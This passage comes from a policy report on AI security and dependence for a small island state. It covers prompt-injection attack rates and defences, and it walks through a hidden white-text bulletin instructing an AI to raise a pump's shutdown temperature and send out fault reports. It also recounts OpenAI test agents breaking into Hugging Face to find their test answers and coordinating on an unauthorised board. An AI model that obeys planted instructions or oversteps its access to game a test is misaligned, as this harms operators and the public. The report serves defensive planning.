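| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The researchers switched off the extra defences that Google normally runs around its models, so the finished products may resist attacks better. The results for open-weight models matter to a small state because it could run these models on its own computers. An intruder can also download the same model and practise on it without leaving a trace in the island's logs. This weakens the case for a local model in the control room, unless the model has no tools and searches only documents that staff have checked.

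These percentages count scenarios, while the competition counted single attempts, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Repeated attempts succeed far more often. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded over 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. Even so, an intruder who can send a hundred documents has a good chance of succeeding.

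An injection can also make the assistant worse at its intended work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test across several families of models, an AI judge rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. The models also completed fewer of their users' tasks, with the completion rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, falling from 77.5% to 62.6%.

### Defences outside the model

Ordinary software around the model has held up better than defences that rely on the model itself. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits the helpdesk, where a program can search answers for a known password or account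 number. It is less useful in the control room, because bad maintenance advice contains no fixed text to search for.

Another approach is to check each action before it happens. Progent does this by comparing every tool request with fixed rules. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open-weight model, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one attack template and one weak model, and describe the result as a single data point.

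A stricter design, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of information came from and refuses actions that untrusted text should not influence. Its developers report that no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. With CaMeL, the assistant completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without it, and processed almost three times as much text. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an agent that can change official records, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

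### Limiting what an AI agent may do

An AI agent can carry out an injected instruction itself, and may finish before anyone checks, whereas a bad answer from an assistant that only answers questions has no effect until a person acts on it. Suppose the island's government computing agency introduces an agent that renews fishing permits. If an applicant uploads a letter containing a hidden instruction, the damage depends on what the agent's account can do.

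The agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, so that the agency can shut it off without cutting off an employee's access. It should receive a new credential for each case, valid for perhaps 15 minutes and only for that applicant's record. The agency can then set a rule for each tool.

| Tool | Permission | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the permit rules | Always | None |
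| Read an applicant's record | Current applicant only | None |
| Draft a renewal | Current applicant only | None |
| Issue the permit | Current applicant only | An employee |
| Change the bank account for refunds | Never | Not applicable |

David C passes on a simple principle for setting such rules: a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Once the permit agent opens an applicant's letter, it may do only what the applicant could do. The principle depends on knowing who wrote the text. If an employee copies a paragraph from an email into a request, the system will treat the paragraph as the employee's own instruction.

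Rules for single tools can also miss harmful combinations. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. It helps to limit how many files or records the agent can handle. If the island issues about ten permits a day, the agent has no reason to open 500 records in an hour. The agency should reserve human approval for the few steps that matter.

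### Estonia's digital identities for AI agents

Estonia wants to build some of these limits into its public services. The Aruait project plans to separate an agent's permission to read from its permission to act. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a related plan to give digital identities to AI agents that act for people, companies or organisations. According to the Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an owner could also restrict an agent to preparing a document or payment, or let it act only up to a set financial limit. People would no longer have to give an assistant all their own access rights.

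Estonia's government first spoke of "AI ID codes", and some newspapers reported that machines would gain legal rights. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan gives agents neither new rights nor legal personhood and only extends the country's existing system for acting on another person's behalf. ERR News later confirmed in *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* that agents will not receive personal identification codes. They could act for someone in government portals, and that person would remain responsible.

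A tax portal could use an agent's identity to check which agent had sent a request and for whom, but not to detect that a malicious web page had misled the agent earlier, because the agent would still present genuine credentials. The financial limit and the separation between viewing and acting are therefore more useful against prompt injection than the identity. Leaving responsibility with owners encourages them to choose narrow permissions, but it could be harsh on an owner who had no way to notice the injection.

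### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they reached internal datasets and several credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) also lists five customer datasets, a database and some code repositories.

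Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. Dubach cautions that the agents may still have been able to make changes. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to collaborate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to ERR News.

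Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They averaged two or three actions a minute for several days, including a weekend. In the earlier example, the island's staff needed 34 minutes to contain a dangerous instruction. An agent working at this speed could take 70 to 100 actions in that time. The island therefore needs a few automatic responses, such as cancelling a credential or disconnecting the assistant when it behaves strangely. A false alarm would do little harm, because staff can work without the assistant for an evening.

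Hugging Face used AI to pick out the suspicious signals and then to analyse the log of the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. This is good advice, but an attack log contains text that an intruder wrote, and the newer GLM-5.3 was among the models that Kurakin and colleagues could almost always manipulate. A model that reads such logs should therefore have no tools and no connection to other systems.

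### One malicious document in the control room

The grid scenario that Thapa and colleagues describe might also unfold in the island's control room. Suppose an intruder takes over the email account of a company that services the island's pumps, and sends the utility a revised maintenance bulletin. In white text on a white background, the intruder has included instructions for any AI model that reads the bulletin to recommend raising a pump's shutdown temperature from 90°C to 120°C and to send recent fault reports to an outside address.

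1. The bulletin arrives by email. Staff accept documents only from the supplier's download site and telephone the supplier about unexpected revisions, using a number they already have. This stops the bulletin unless the intruder also controls the site or a busy employee skips the call.
2. A program prepares the bulletin for searching. It converts each page to an image and reads the words from the image, so the white text disappears. An intruder who writes the same advice in visible words gets past this step.
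3. The bulletin waits outside the assistant's document store until an engineer has compared it with the previous edition. A shutdown temperature that has risen by 30 degrees should stand out, though a tired reader could miss it in a long document.
4. An engineer asks why a pump is overheating, and the search program passes the bulletin to the model. A well-trained model may ignore the instruction. The utility should plan as if it will obey.
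5. The model tries to send out the fault reports. It has no email or web tool, and the program that displays its answers removes links and images that could carry data to another site. The theft fails, however persuasive the text was.
6. The false advice appears on the screen with a page reference. A colleague checks that page in the local manuals. If the local copy came from the same email, it will confirm the mistake, so the utility needs an edition that nobody can overwrite, such as the printed one that came with the pump.
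7. If both engineers accept the advice, the pump still shuts down at 90°C. A separate protective device controls the limit, and changing it requires a key and a visit to the pump.

Once someone discovers the forgery, staff can use the log to find which answers drew on the bulletin and recheck the decisions that followed. David C also recommends watching for failed tool requests, because intruders usually need several attempts to get an injection right. The blocked attempt in step 5 could have alerted staff before anyone read the false advice.

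A more patient intruder would use the bulletin to request a smaller change, such as greasing a bearing every six months instead of every three. This change needs no tool and breaks no safety limit, and the pump would fail early for what looked like ordinary reasons. Only the telephone call and the comparisons with older manuals could catch it.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could show that prompt injection is preventable by building a model in which a document's text cannot act as an instruction, much as parameterised queries protect a database, but nobody has yet done this. Until then, the evidence has to come from failed attacks, and it is easy to misread. For example, the weaker attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, but the stronger one succeeded in 34.

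A better test would keep the defence fixed and attack it with each new generation of models. If the attacks' success rate stayed near zero over several generations, prevention would look plausible. If it rose each time, operators would have to rely on containment. Outsiders can seldom repeat the strongest attacks because researchers withhold their tools for fear of misuse. Government AI institutes could hold the tools and run the tests for everyone. Public competitions also help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a new three-week contest against agent systems in commercial use.

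Containment needs its own tests. Narisetty and colleagues want tests in which attackers who know the rules of a defence such as Progent, and have full access to each model's weights, try to defeat it on several models. If these attacks fail, operators could trust the rules to block forbidden actions.

Such a result would still not show whether engineers would follow bad advice. To test that, researchers would have to put control-room engineers in a simulator with an assistant, plant a few false documents among the genuine ones, and count how often the engineers followed unsafe advice. They could then repeat the exercise with each check added in turn. The island could run a small version on a training evening, with its own engineers and one forged bulletin.

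## Does reliance on a few operators make a small state safer or more fragile?

The island's control room and its citizens' helpdesk use the same rented model and the same international cable. Sharing lets a small country afford better protection than each service could buy alone, but it also means that a single failure can disrupt all the services at once.

### Five separate providers or one shared provider

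Suppose the island has five public services: power and water control, the telephone network, hospital records, government payments and the helpdesk. Each has its own provider, each provider has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that at least one service suffers a breach is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. The chance that all five do so in the same year is 0.02⁵, about three in a billion. Now suppose that all five services move to one provider, whose better security cuts the chance of a breach to 1%, and that a breach there always hits every service.

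| Chance in a given year | Five separate providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| At least one service hit | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two or more services hit | 0.4% | 1% |
| All five services hit | 0.0000003% | 1% |
| Average number of services hit | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Sharing makes breaches about ten times rarer and halves the average number of services hit. But the island is still worse off with sharing if losing all five services together does more than ten times as much harm as losing one.

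That could easily happen if the island's own staff do the repairs. Suppose one team needs a week per service and can work on only one at a time. If all five services fail together, the first returns after one week and the last after five, so the island loses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 weeks of service. On average, the island then loses 0.15 weeks of service a year with the shared provider, compared with 0.10 with separate providers. If the shared provider's staff restored everything within a week, this average loss would fall to 0.05 weeks.

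The calculation for separate providers depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. Five companies may rent space from the same cloud, accept the same government login or load the same software package. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that a failure in something shared like this disables all five services, whether they have one provider or five. The chance of losing everything with separate providers then rises from three in a billion to 0.5%, more than a million times higher. With a shared provider, it rises from 1% to about 1.5%. A ministry that judged its protection against such failures by the number of its contracts would greatly overestimate it.

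### Government networks in Vanuatu and Bermuda

None of the following cases was an attack on an AI system. They matter here because a small state's AI would usually depend on the same networks, logins and staff.

Vanuatu, a country of about 320,000 people, lost the use of government email on 6 November 2022, its new government's first day in office. Every government computer service then went down, including those for taxes, driving licences and medical information. NPR's *The Pacific island nation of Vanuatu has been knocked offline* notes that many of the networks were centrally connected. After more than three weeks, the prime minister said staff had restored 70% of services.

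Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others* attributes the failure to ransomware, which criminals use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Hospitals cancelled operations because doctors could not read patients' histories. The intruders apparently encrypted the backups too, and rebuilding the servers took several months. Glen Craig, chair of the Vanuatu Business Resilience Council, said most of the recovered information came from people's personal backup drives. Neither the government nor the Australian team that helped it has explained in detail how the intruders got in.

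Carsten Rudolph, a cybersecurity professor at Monash University, said the slow recovery seemed to have left a clean system, whereas Costa Rica suffered different kinds of attack for months in 2022.

Much of the public disruption from the 2023 cyberattack on Bermuda's government came from staff shutting systems down in response. Intruders entered the government's systems on the evening of 20 September, and officers noticed the next morning. Staff tried to isolate the point of entry, then had to disable every connected device and finally take down the whole network, according to Insurance Journal. The Record's *Bermuda’s premier attributes system outages to ‘Russia-based’ attackers* reports that all departments were affected. Internet, email and telephone services failed, cashiers took only cash and cheques, and the House of Assembly postponed a session.

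Bermuda's transport, schools and hospital services continued, probably because they did not depend on the government network. Restoration was under way by 25 September, but the government had not yet published a timetable.

### Tonga's health records

On 15 June 2025, ransomware disabled core services at Tonga's Ministry of Health and disrupted the national healthcare network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *INC Ransom affiliate model enabling targeting of critical networks*, written with the Tongan and New Zealand cyber agencies, links the attack to the criminal group INC Ransom. The group's partners usually enter networks with stolen credentials or through unpatched devices.

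Attackers locked Tonga's National Health Information System, which hospitals use to register patients and record their details (The Record, *Tonga Ministry of Health hit with cyberattack*). Nine days later, staff still could not get into it, and the minister had told hospitals to keep records on paper (Siasau, 2025, *Doctors revert to paper records while health system hackers demand ransom*).

Accounts of the recovery conflict. In Kaniva Tonga's *Backup system accelerates Tonga health system recovery after cyberattack says Minister* (2025), the health minister, ‘Ana ‘Akau’ola, says an Australian team restored the system in two weeks with the help of a backup. But RNZ's *Little progress in Tonga battle to overcome cyber breach* (2025) reported after three weeks that hospital staff were still relying on handwritten notes. Both accounts could be true, because a server may be running again before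 every ward can use it. When planning for recovery, a hospital should therefore measure the time until a nurse can open a patient's record.

### The Pacific cable fault of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, equipment failed on the Manatua cable, which links Samoa, Niue, the Cook Islands and French Polynesia. PINA, a Pacific news service, places the fault about 144 kilometres off Samoa, near a device that boosts the optical signal. The cable's owners found no sign of an earthquake or an anchor strike. Niue still had internet service, but it was slower, and the Government of Niue (2026) warned that this could continue until a specialised ship made permanent repairs.

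During the Manatua cable outage, Vodafone in the Cook Islands switched to a satellite link that could carry only a quarter of normal internet demand. It later rerouted traffic through Tahiti over the undamaged part of the cable (Henderson, 2026, *Vodafone Cook Islands Responds to Manatua Cable Outage*). The cable therefore provided a second route only for islands it still connected to Tahiti.

Repair times also depend on whether a repair ship is available. An earthquake broke Tonga's domestic cable on 29 June 2024, and the repair ship spent more than a week in Fiji waiting for a propeller part. Talanoa o Tonga reported that the company expected to finish the repair on 15 August, 47 days after the break.

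Smaller Caribbean economies typically own no share in their cables and have little say in who gets repairs first, according to GSMA's *Cybersecurity in Small Island Developing States (SIDS)* (2026). Niue and the Cook Islands are better placed because companies from both belong to the Manatua consortium, but they still had to wait for a repair ship.

### How the same failures would affect the island's AI

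The island's two AI systems would respond differently to these failures, because the forecasting model runs locally and the assistant runs abroad.

| Failure | Forecasting model | Rented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders encrypt the central network, as in Vanuatu | Stops if its server is on that network, and stays down if the backups are too | Stops for anyone who cannot log in |
| Staff shut down the network to contain an intruder, as in Bermuda | Stops if it uses that network, even if the intruder never touched it | Stops for anyone who needs that network |
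| Ransomware locks hospital records, as in Tonga | Keeps working | Keeps working, but cannot look up a patient |
| The cable slows to a quarter of normal demand, as in the Cook Islands | Keeps working, because meter readings stay on the island | Slows down, but may remain usable |

Text needs little network capacity. A helpdesk handling 2,000 questions a day, at 20 kilobytes per exchange, would use 40 megabytes a day, less than many short videos. The telecom company could keep the assistant usable by giving its traffic priority.

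Shared logins are a more serious weakness. If engineers, doctors and AI agents all use one government login service, a failure there locks them all out of systems that still work. The power company should therefore keep a few emergency control-room accounts that don't depend on the shared service.

Staff shortages would further delay the AI's return. After an attack like the one on Vanuatu, the island's specialists would first restore emergency telephones, hospital records and salaries. Reconnecting an AI assistant might take only an afternoon, but the specialists might not get to it for weeks. Operators should plan for that delay as well as for the repair.

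### Five days without card payments in Mozambique

A service can also fail without any intrusion. Mozambique is much larger than a small state, but in 2018 nearly all its banks used one payment network, run by SIMO. The central bank owned 51% of SIMO and commercial banks owned the rest. The network depended on software from a Portuguese supplier, Bizfirst, which cut it off on Friday 16 November, as Club of Mozambique reported.

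Bizfirst said SIMO had used its software for more than two years without paying, while SIMO said it had paid in advance. According to Club of Mozambique, Bizfirst also said it had issued warnings on 7 November and on 16 November, the day of the cut-off.

Nhamire and Hill (2018) reported that about 2.2 million bank cards were affected, and that Mozambique's main business association said some retailers' daily sales had fallen by as much as 90%. The World Bank's *Protecting Mozambique's digital future* reports that patients could not pay doctors by card and drivers could not buy fuel. It treats the case as a failure of availability alone, since no attacker had to read or change anything.

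The central bank had already identified another supplier, but that company could not take over in time. The governor refused to resume relations with Bizfirst, so the commercial banks negotiated by telephone and agreed to pay €3 million, down from an initial demand of €5 million. Crisis24's *Mozambique* (2018) dates the end of the outage to 21 November.

Millennium BIM, the country's largest bank, had its own payment system and kept working. This is good evidence for keeping at least one important operator outside a shared system, though it did little for other banks' customers. The dispute also shows how long a full replacement can take. The Bank of Mozambique, the central bank, announced in *National Switch Fully Operational* that all commercial banks had been using only the new platform since 19 November 2023, five years after the failure.

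Changing supplier did not remove every shared cause of failure. On 11 February 2026, vandals damaged the payment network's main fibre connection and the backup link failed at the same time, according to SIMO's *Nota de esclarecimento* (2026). Some cash machines and card readers stopped working, but SIMO restored service the same day. A backup adds little protection if one event can disable both links.

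### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a program sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The program lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

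The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that older and less capable models could find the same software flaws. Foreign customers could not settle this dispute. The banks in Mozambique could at least pay their supplier, but paying Anthropic would not have lifted a government order.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls against AI models unprecedented. US officials had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside those controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Even a small state that had read the rules carefully would probably not have expected the order.

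Anthropic's other models kept working. In its own products, new conversations moved to another model, but open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Requests to Fable 5 from outside programs also failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). If the island's helpdesk program had been set to use Fable 5 specifically, it would have stopped working until someone chose another model. With an alternative prepared in advance, the switch might take minutes.

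### Which foreign users lost access

Every foreign customer of Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July. Britain's AI minister confirmed that customers there were affected. Anthropic had released the model only on 9 June, so few foreign customers could have built an essential service on it.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users. It has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations for defensive security work. In early June the company was extending Mythos access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) names three that the order cut off: the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Samsung Electronics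 and SK Telecom.

SK Telecom should probably not be on that list. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites a Wired report that the company had lost access days earlier, when the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke it over alleged links to China. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join the programme but then learned that it would get no access, so it lost a promised service rather than one it was known to be using.

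Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two American companies among them, Cisco and Dragos, and reports that Anthropic had not explained how it decided who kept access.

American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first. The government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Some of them operate or defend American critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic was still arranging access for its foreign partners. An operator on the island would have had no claim to be among the first, even if its need was urgent.

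After the order, politicians in several allied countries described access to leading AI models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The known effects do not yet justify that description, because none of the foreign users named here was a public service in a small state, and customers could move to older models. But the order shows that a provider's government can withdraw a model from the whole world within hours. The effects would be much worse if a similar order covered all of a provider's models, or a model that hospitals had used for years.

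### What customers can see of a provider's security

Supporters of large providers can point out that the intruders in Vanuatu, Bermuda and Tonga got into governments' own systems. Small teams have trouble defending such systems. GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, says national cybersecurity teams in many Caribbean island states have fewer than ten specialists, who often have to write strategy, handle incidents and run public awareness programmes at the same time.

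Customers may never hear about a large provider's security flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds that cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws that they can fix without customers doing anything. A US government review of a 2023 break-in at Microsoft recommended disclosing these flaws. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish their critical flaws, but each company still decides which flaws are critical.

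Silent repairs are often welcome because a small agency has nothing to install. But suppose a flaw let one customer read another's data, and an intruder used it to copy the helpdesk's passwords a week before the repair. The repair would close the flaw, but the stolen passwords would still work, and the agency would have no reason to change them unless the provider warned it.

Two providers can also have the same flaw. Companies that develop their cloud services separately may still use the same free software or similar designs, and nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one service exists in another. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in an NVIDIA toolkit used by many AI services. The flaw let a program escape the isolated space it was supposed to run in, and it affected customers of different cloud companies. If the island had paid for two providers,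 this flaw might have exposed its systems at both.

Strong security does not prevent large outages either. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT unavailable, along with government, hospital and bank websites. On 5 December, Cloudflare rushed out protection against a serious flaw in other companies' software, and the change triggered a hidden bug in its own. That outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic, according to *Mass Criticality*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. One quick change by a large provider can protect or disrupt thousands of customers at once.

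RUSI's commentary recommends that operators who cannot avoid sharing a provider use variety at other levels of the system. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers while Linux machines kept working. Earlier that year, another fault in the same product had disabled some Linux servers but did not affect Windows. The island's power company could run its backup forecast on a different operating system from its main one.

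A large provider probably reduces the island's risk of an ordinary intrusion, but the island cannot check whether the yearly chance is really 1%. If it is above 2%, sharing a provider no longer reduces even the average number of services hit.

Better records might not settle the question for years. Suppose that 20 small states kept complete records for five years and saw two serious breaches in total. The observed rate would be 2% per state per year, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% (at the 95% confidence level). Actual records are less complete, because Caribbean organisations often do not report incidents, according to GSMA. A small state would therefore do better to test directly how its services cope with a failure.

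### How little anyone knows about dependence on AI

Even large countries do not know how much their essential services depend on AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK government's AI Security Institute to develop a way to monitor this dependence. It reports that little is known about where operators use AI, how dependent on it they are becoming and whether they could recover from a failure. Evidence is often scattered across sectors, and no method of assessing the problem is widely used.

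The researchers are collecting detailed evidence on energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. They are combining interviews and surveys with workshops for operators and regulators. Their framework separates three things that a simple list of AI systems would mix together:

- how much an operator uses AI
- what could make that use fragile, such as reliance on one supplier or staff losing their skills
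- how well the operator has prepared for failure

The island's forecasting model would score high on the first measure because staff use it every evening. Even so, it could pose only a modest danger if the company keeps enough spare generating capacity and staff can make their own estimate. The helpdesk might use AI less often but be more fragile if the agency has dismissed the people who used to answer the telephone.

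Relying on a few operators makes the island more vulnerable to a single failure, but it also makes its dependencies much easier to map. One official could interview the island's three main operators and its hospital in a few weeks, whereas the UK has to survey many companies in each sector.

### What a small state could measure

The island could begin by identifying its shared dependencies. Each operator would list everything whose loss would stop an important service within a day, including logins, cloud companies, cables, software packages and named employees. The official would then combine the lists and count how many services need each item. Suppliers should make the same list, because two companies may rent computers from the same cloud company. The finished list would be valuable to an intruder, so the government should keep it off shared networks.

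The next measurement is the time it takes to switch provider, from losing the first one until the replacement gives correct answers to real users. It should include the time spent on approvals, new credentials and any new contract. Mozambique's experience suggests recording two figures, one for an emergency arrangement and another for a permanent replacement.

Operators could measure how many hours a service can run without AI by switching the AI off and timing how long the service meets a standard they set beforehand. The power company's standard might be keeping 20 megawatts of spare capacity, and the helpdesk's might be answering callers within 30 minutes. Staff should be ready to switch the AI back on and should end the test early if anyone is in danger.

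The results are more useful side by side, as in the following invented figures. The "time without adequate service" is the time needed to restore or replace something minus the time that services can manage without it.

| What fails | Services affected | How long the weakest service can manage | Time to restore or replace | Time without adequate service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented language model | Helpdesk, control-room assistant | 10 days | 4 hours | None |
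| Demand forecast | Power supply | 14 days | 12 hours | None |
| Government login | Hospital records, payments, helpdesk | 8 hours | 72 hours | 64 hours |
| International cable | Card payments, helpdesk | 2 hours | 6 hours, by satellite | 4 hours |

On these figures, the island should fund the government login next, even though neither AI system would be usable for long without people to maintain it. That priority could change quickly if the helpdesk replaced its last human staff with AI agents. Its ten-day margin might then fall to a few minutes, and a four-hour switch would cause a public outage. Operators should therefore repeat the tests every year and before they cut staff.

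The government can test several failures together by running an exercise in which a major provider disappears, as RUSI's commentary recommends. On the island, this would show whether two services depend on the same satellite link or the same engineer. If the hospital and the power company each needed that engineer for six hours on the first day, one of them would have to wait, even though each had passed its own test.

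Short drills can also overstate how long staff could keep planning generation by hand. Suppose this takes two extra hours each evening, or 14 hours a week, and the control-room team can work 100 hours of overtime before it needs relief. The team could manage for about seven weeks. Under the Australian guidance on isolation, operators should plan for three months, so the company would need to train more people or find a quicker manual method.

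## Can laws and outside help make up for scarce staff?

A government can order its operators to test their backups and train staff to work without AI, but in small island states the office that checks whether they do may be very small. Shareef, the Maldives' minister of state responsible for technology until 2023, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in these states have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. The examples below assume that the island's regulator has three security specialists.

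### What NIS2 requires of operators

The NIS2 Directive is the European Union's main cybersecurity law for essential services, and each member state puts it into effect through its own legislation. It applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health, and to an organisation of any size that is a country's only provider of an essential service. If the island were a member, the directive would cover its power and water company however few people worked there.

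Operators must take security measures in proportion to their size and the risks they face. These include controlling access, keeping backups, training staff, and considering the security of direct suppliers, such as a company that rents them an AI model. Directors must approve the measures and may be liable if the operator breaks the rules.

After a significant incident, the operator reports to a national response team or the regulator:

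- within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an early warning that mentions any suspicion of a malicious act or possible effects in other countries
- within 72 hours, a first assessment of how serious it is
- within a month of that assessment, a final report with the likely cause

The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours if it can, and give advice if the operator asks. For a company with three security staff, that advice may be worth more than the effort of reporting.

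### When AI counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include safety components used to run road traffic and critical digital infrastructure or to supply water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider of such a system must protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example through data poisoning.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their regulators.

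| High-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| System already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers may keep selling new units of the same design. Industrial equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, so well into the 2040s some operators could still be running AI that never had to meet these rules.

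The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The island's forecasting model is a borderline case because it mainly saves fuel, but a low forecast could cut power to patients who depend on medical equipment at home. The company could argue that its spare capacity and its staff's own estimates would prevent a model failure from endangering anyone.

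### Whether an attack on a model counts

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Model weights are stored data, so copying or replacing them would count. The operator must report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, but can choose whether to report a near miss.

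The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only those that have already done harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The system's provider normally has 15 days to report it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a limit of two days for disrupted infrastructure and ten for a death. An operator that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

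Where NIS2 already applies, the draft would also avoid duplicate reports by limiting those under the AI Act to violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The table applies both laws to the island as if it were a member state.

| Event | NIS2 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the forecasting weights and districts lose power | Report within 24 hours | Probably none, because the draft guidance leaves this to NIS2 |
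| Staff find falsified meter readings before training on them | Probably report, because the readings could have caused severe disruption | None, because no harm has occurred |
| Software blocks a hidden instruction sent to the assistant | Voluntary report of a near miss | None |
| A thief copies the foreign provider's weights | None from the agency, whose service still works | Possibly a report from the provider, under separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models |

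The reporting deadlines start when someone becomes aware of the incident. If slow data poisoning looks like ordinary drift, nobody may have to report it. Shorter deadlines would not help, but a regulator could require checks that might reveal the poisoning, such as comparing meter totals with generator output.

### The British bill and Singapore's law

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was before the House of Lords in October 2026. As introduced in November 2025, it would extend existing rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers. Like NIS2, it would require incident reports within 24 and 72 hours.

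In October the government said it was also looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. She also warned that only the operators who suffer an incident might have to report it. That would be a serious gap, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. When the company disclosed it, it did not yet know that the agents involved were OpenAI's, so its report could not have warned anyone else about them.

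Singapore sets a shorter deadline. Owners of critical computer systems there must report certain incidents within two hours of learning of them. They must also assess their risks every year and arrange an audit at least every two years. Amendments passed in 2024 require essential services that depend on another company's systems to obtain legally binding security commitments from that company. Singapore has about six million people and a well-staffed cybersecurity agency, so the island could copy its rules more easily than its enforcement.

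### What makes security rules work

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American security rules for chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health care, payment cards and government contractors. They concluded that such rules need clear requirements, ways to verify and enforce compliance, and an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise.

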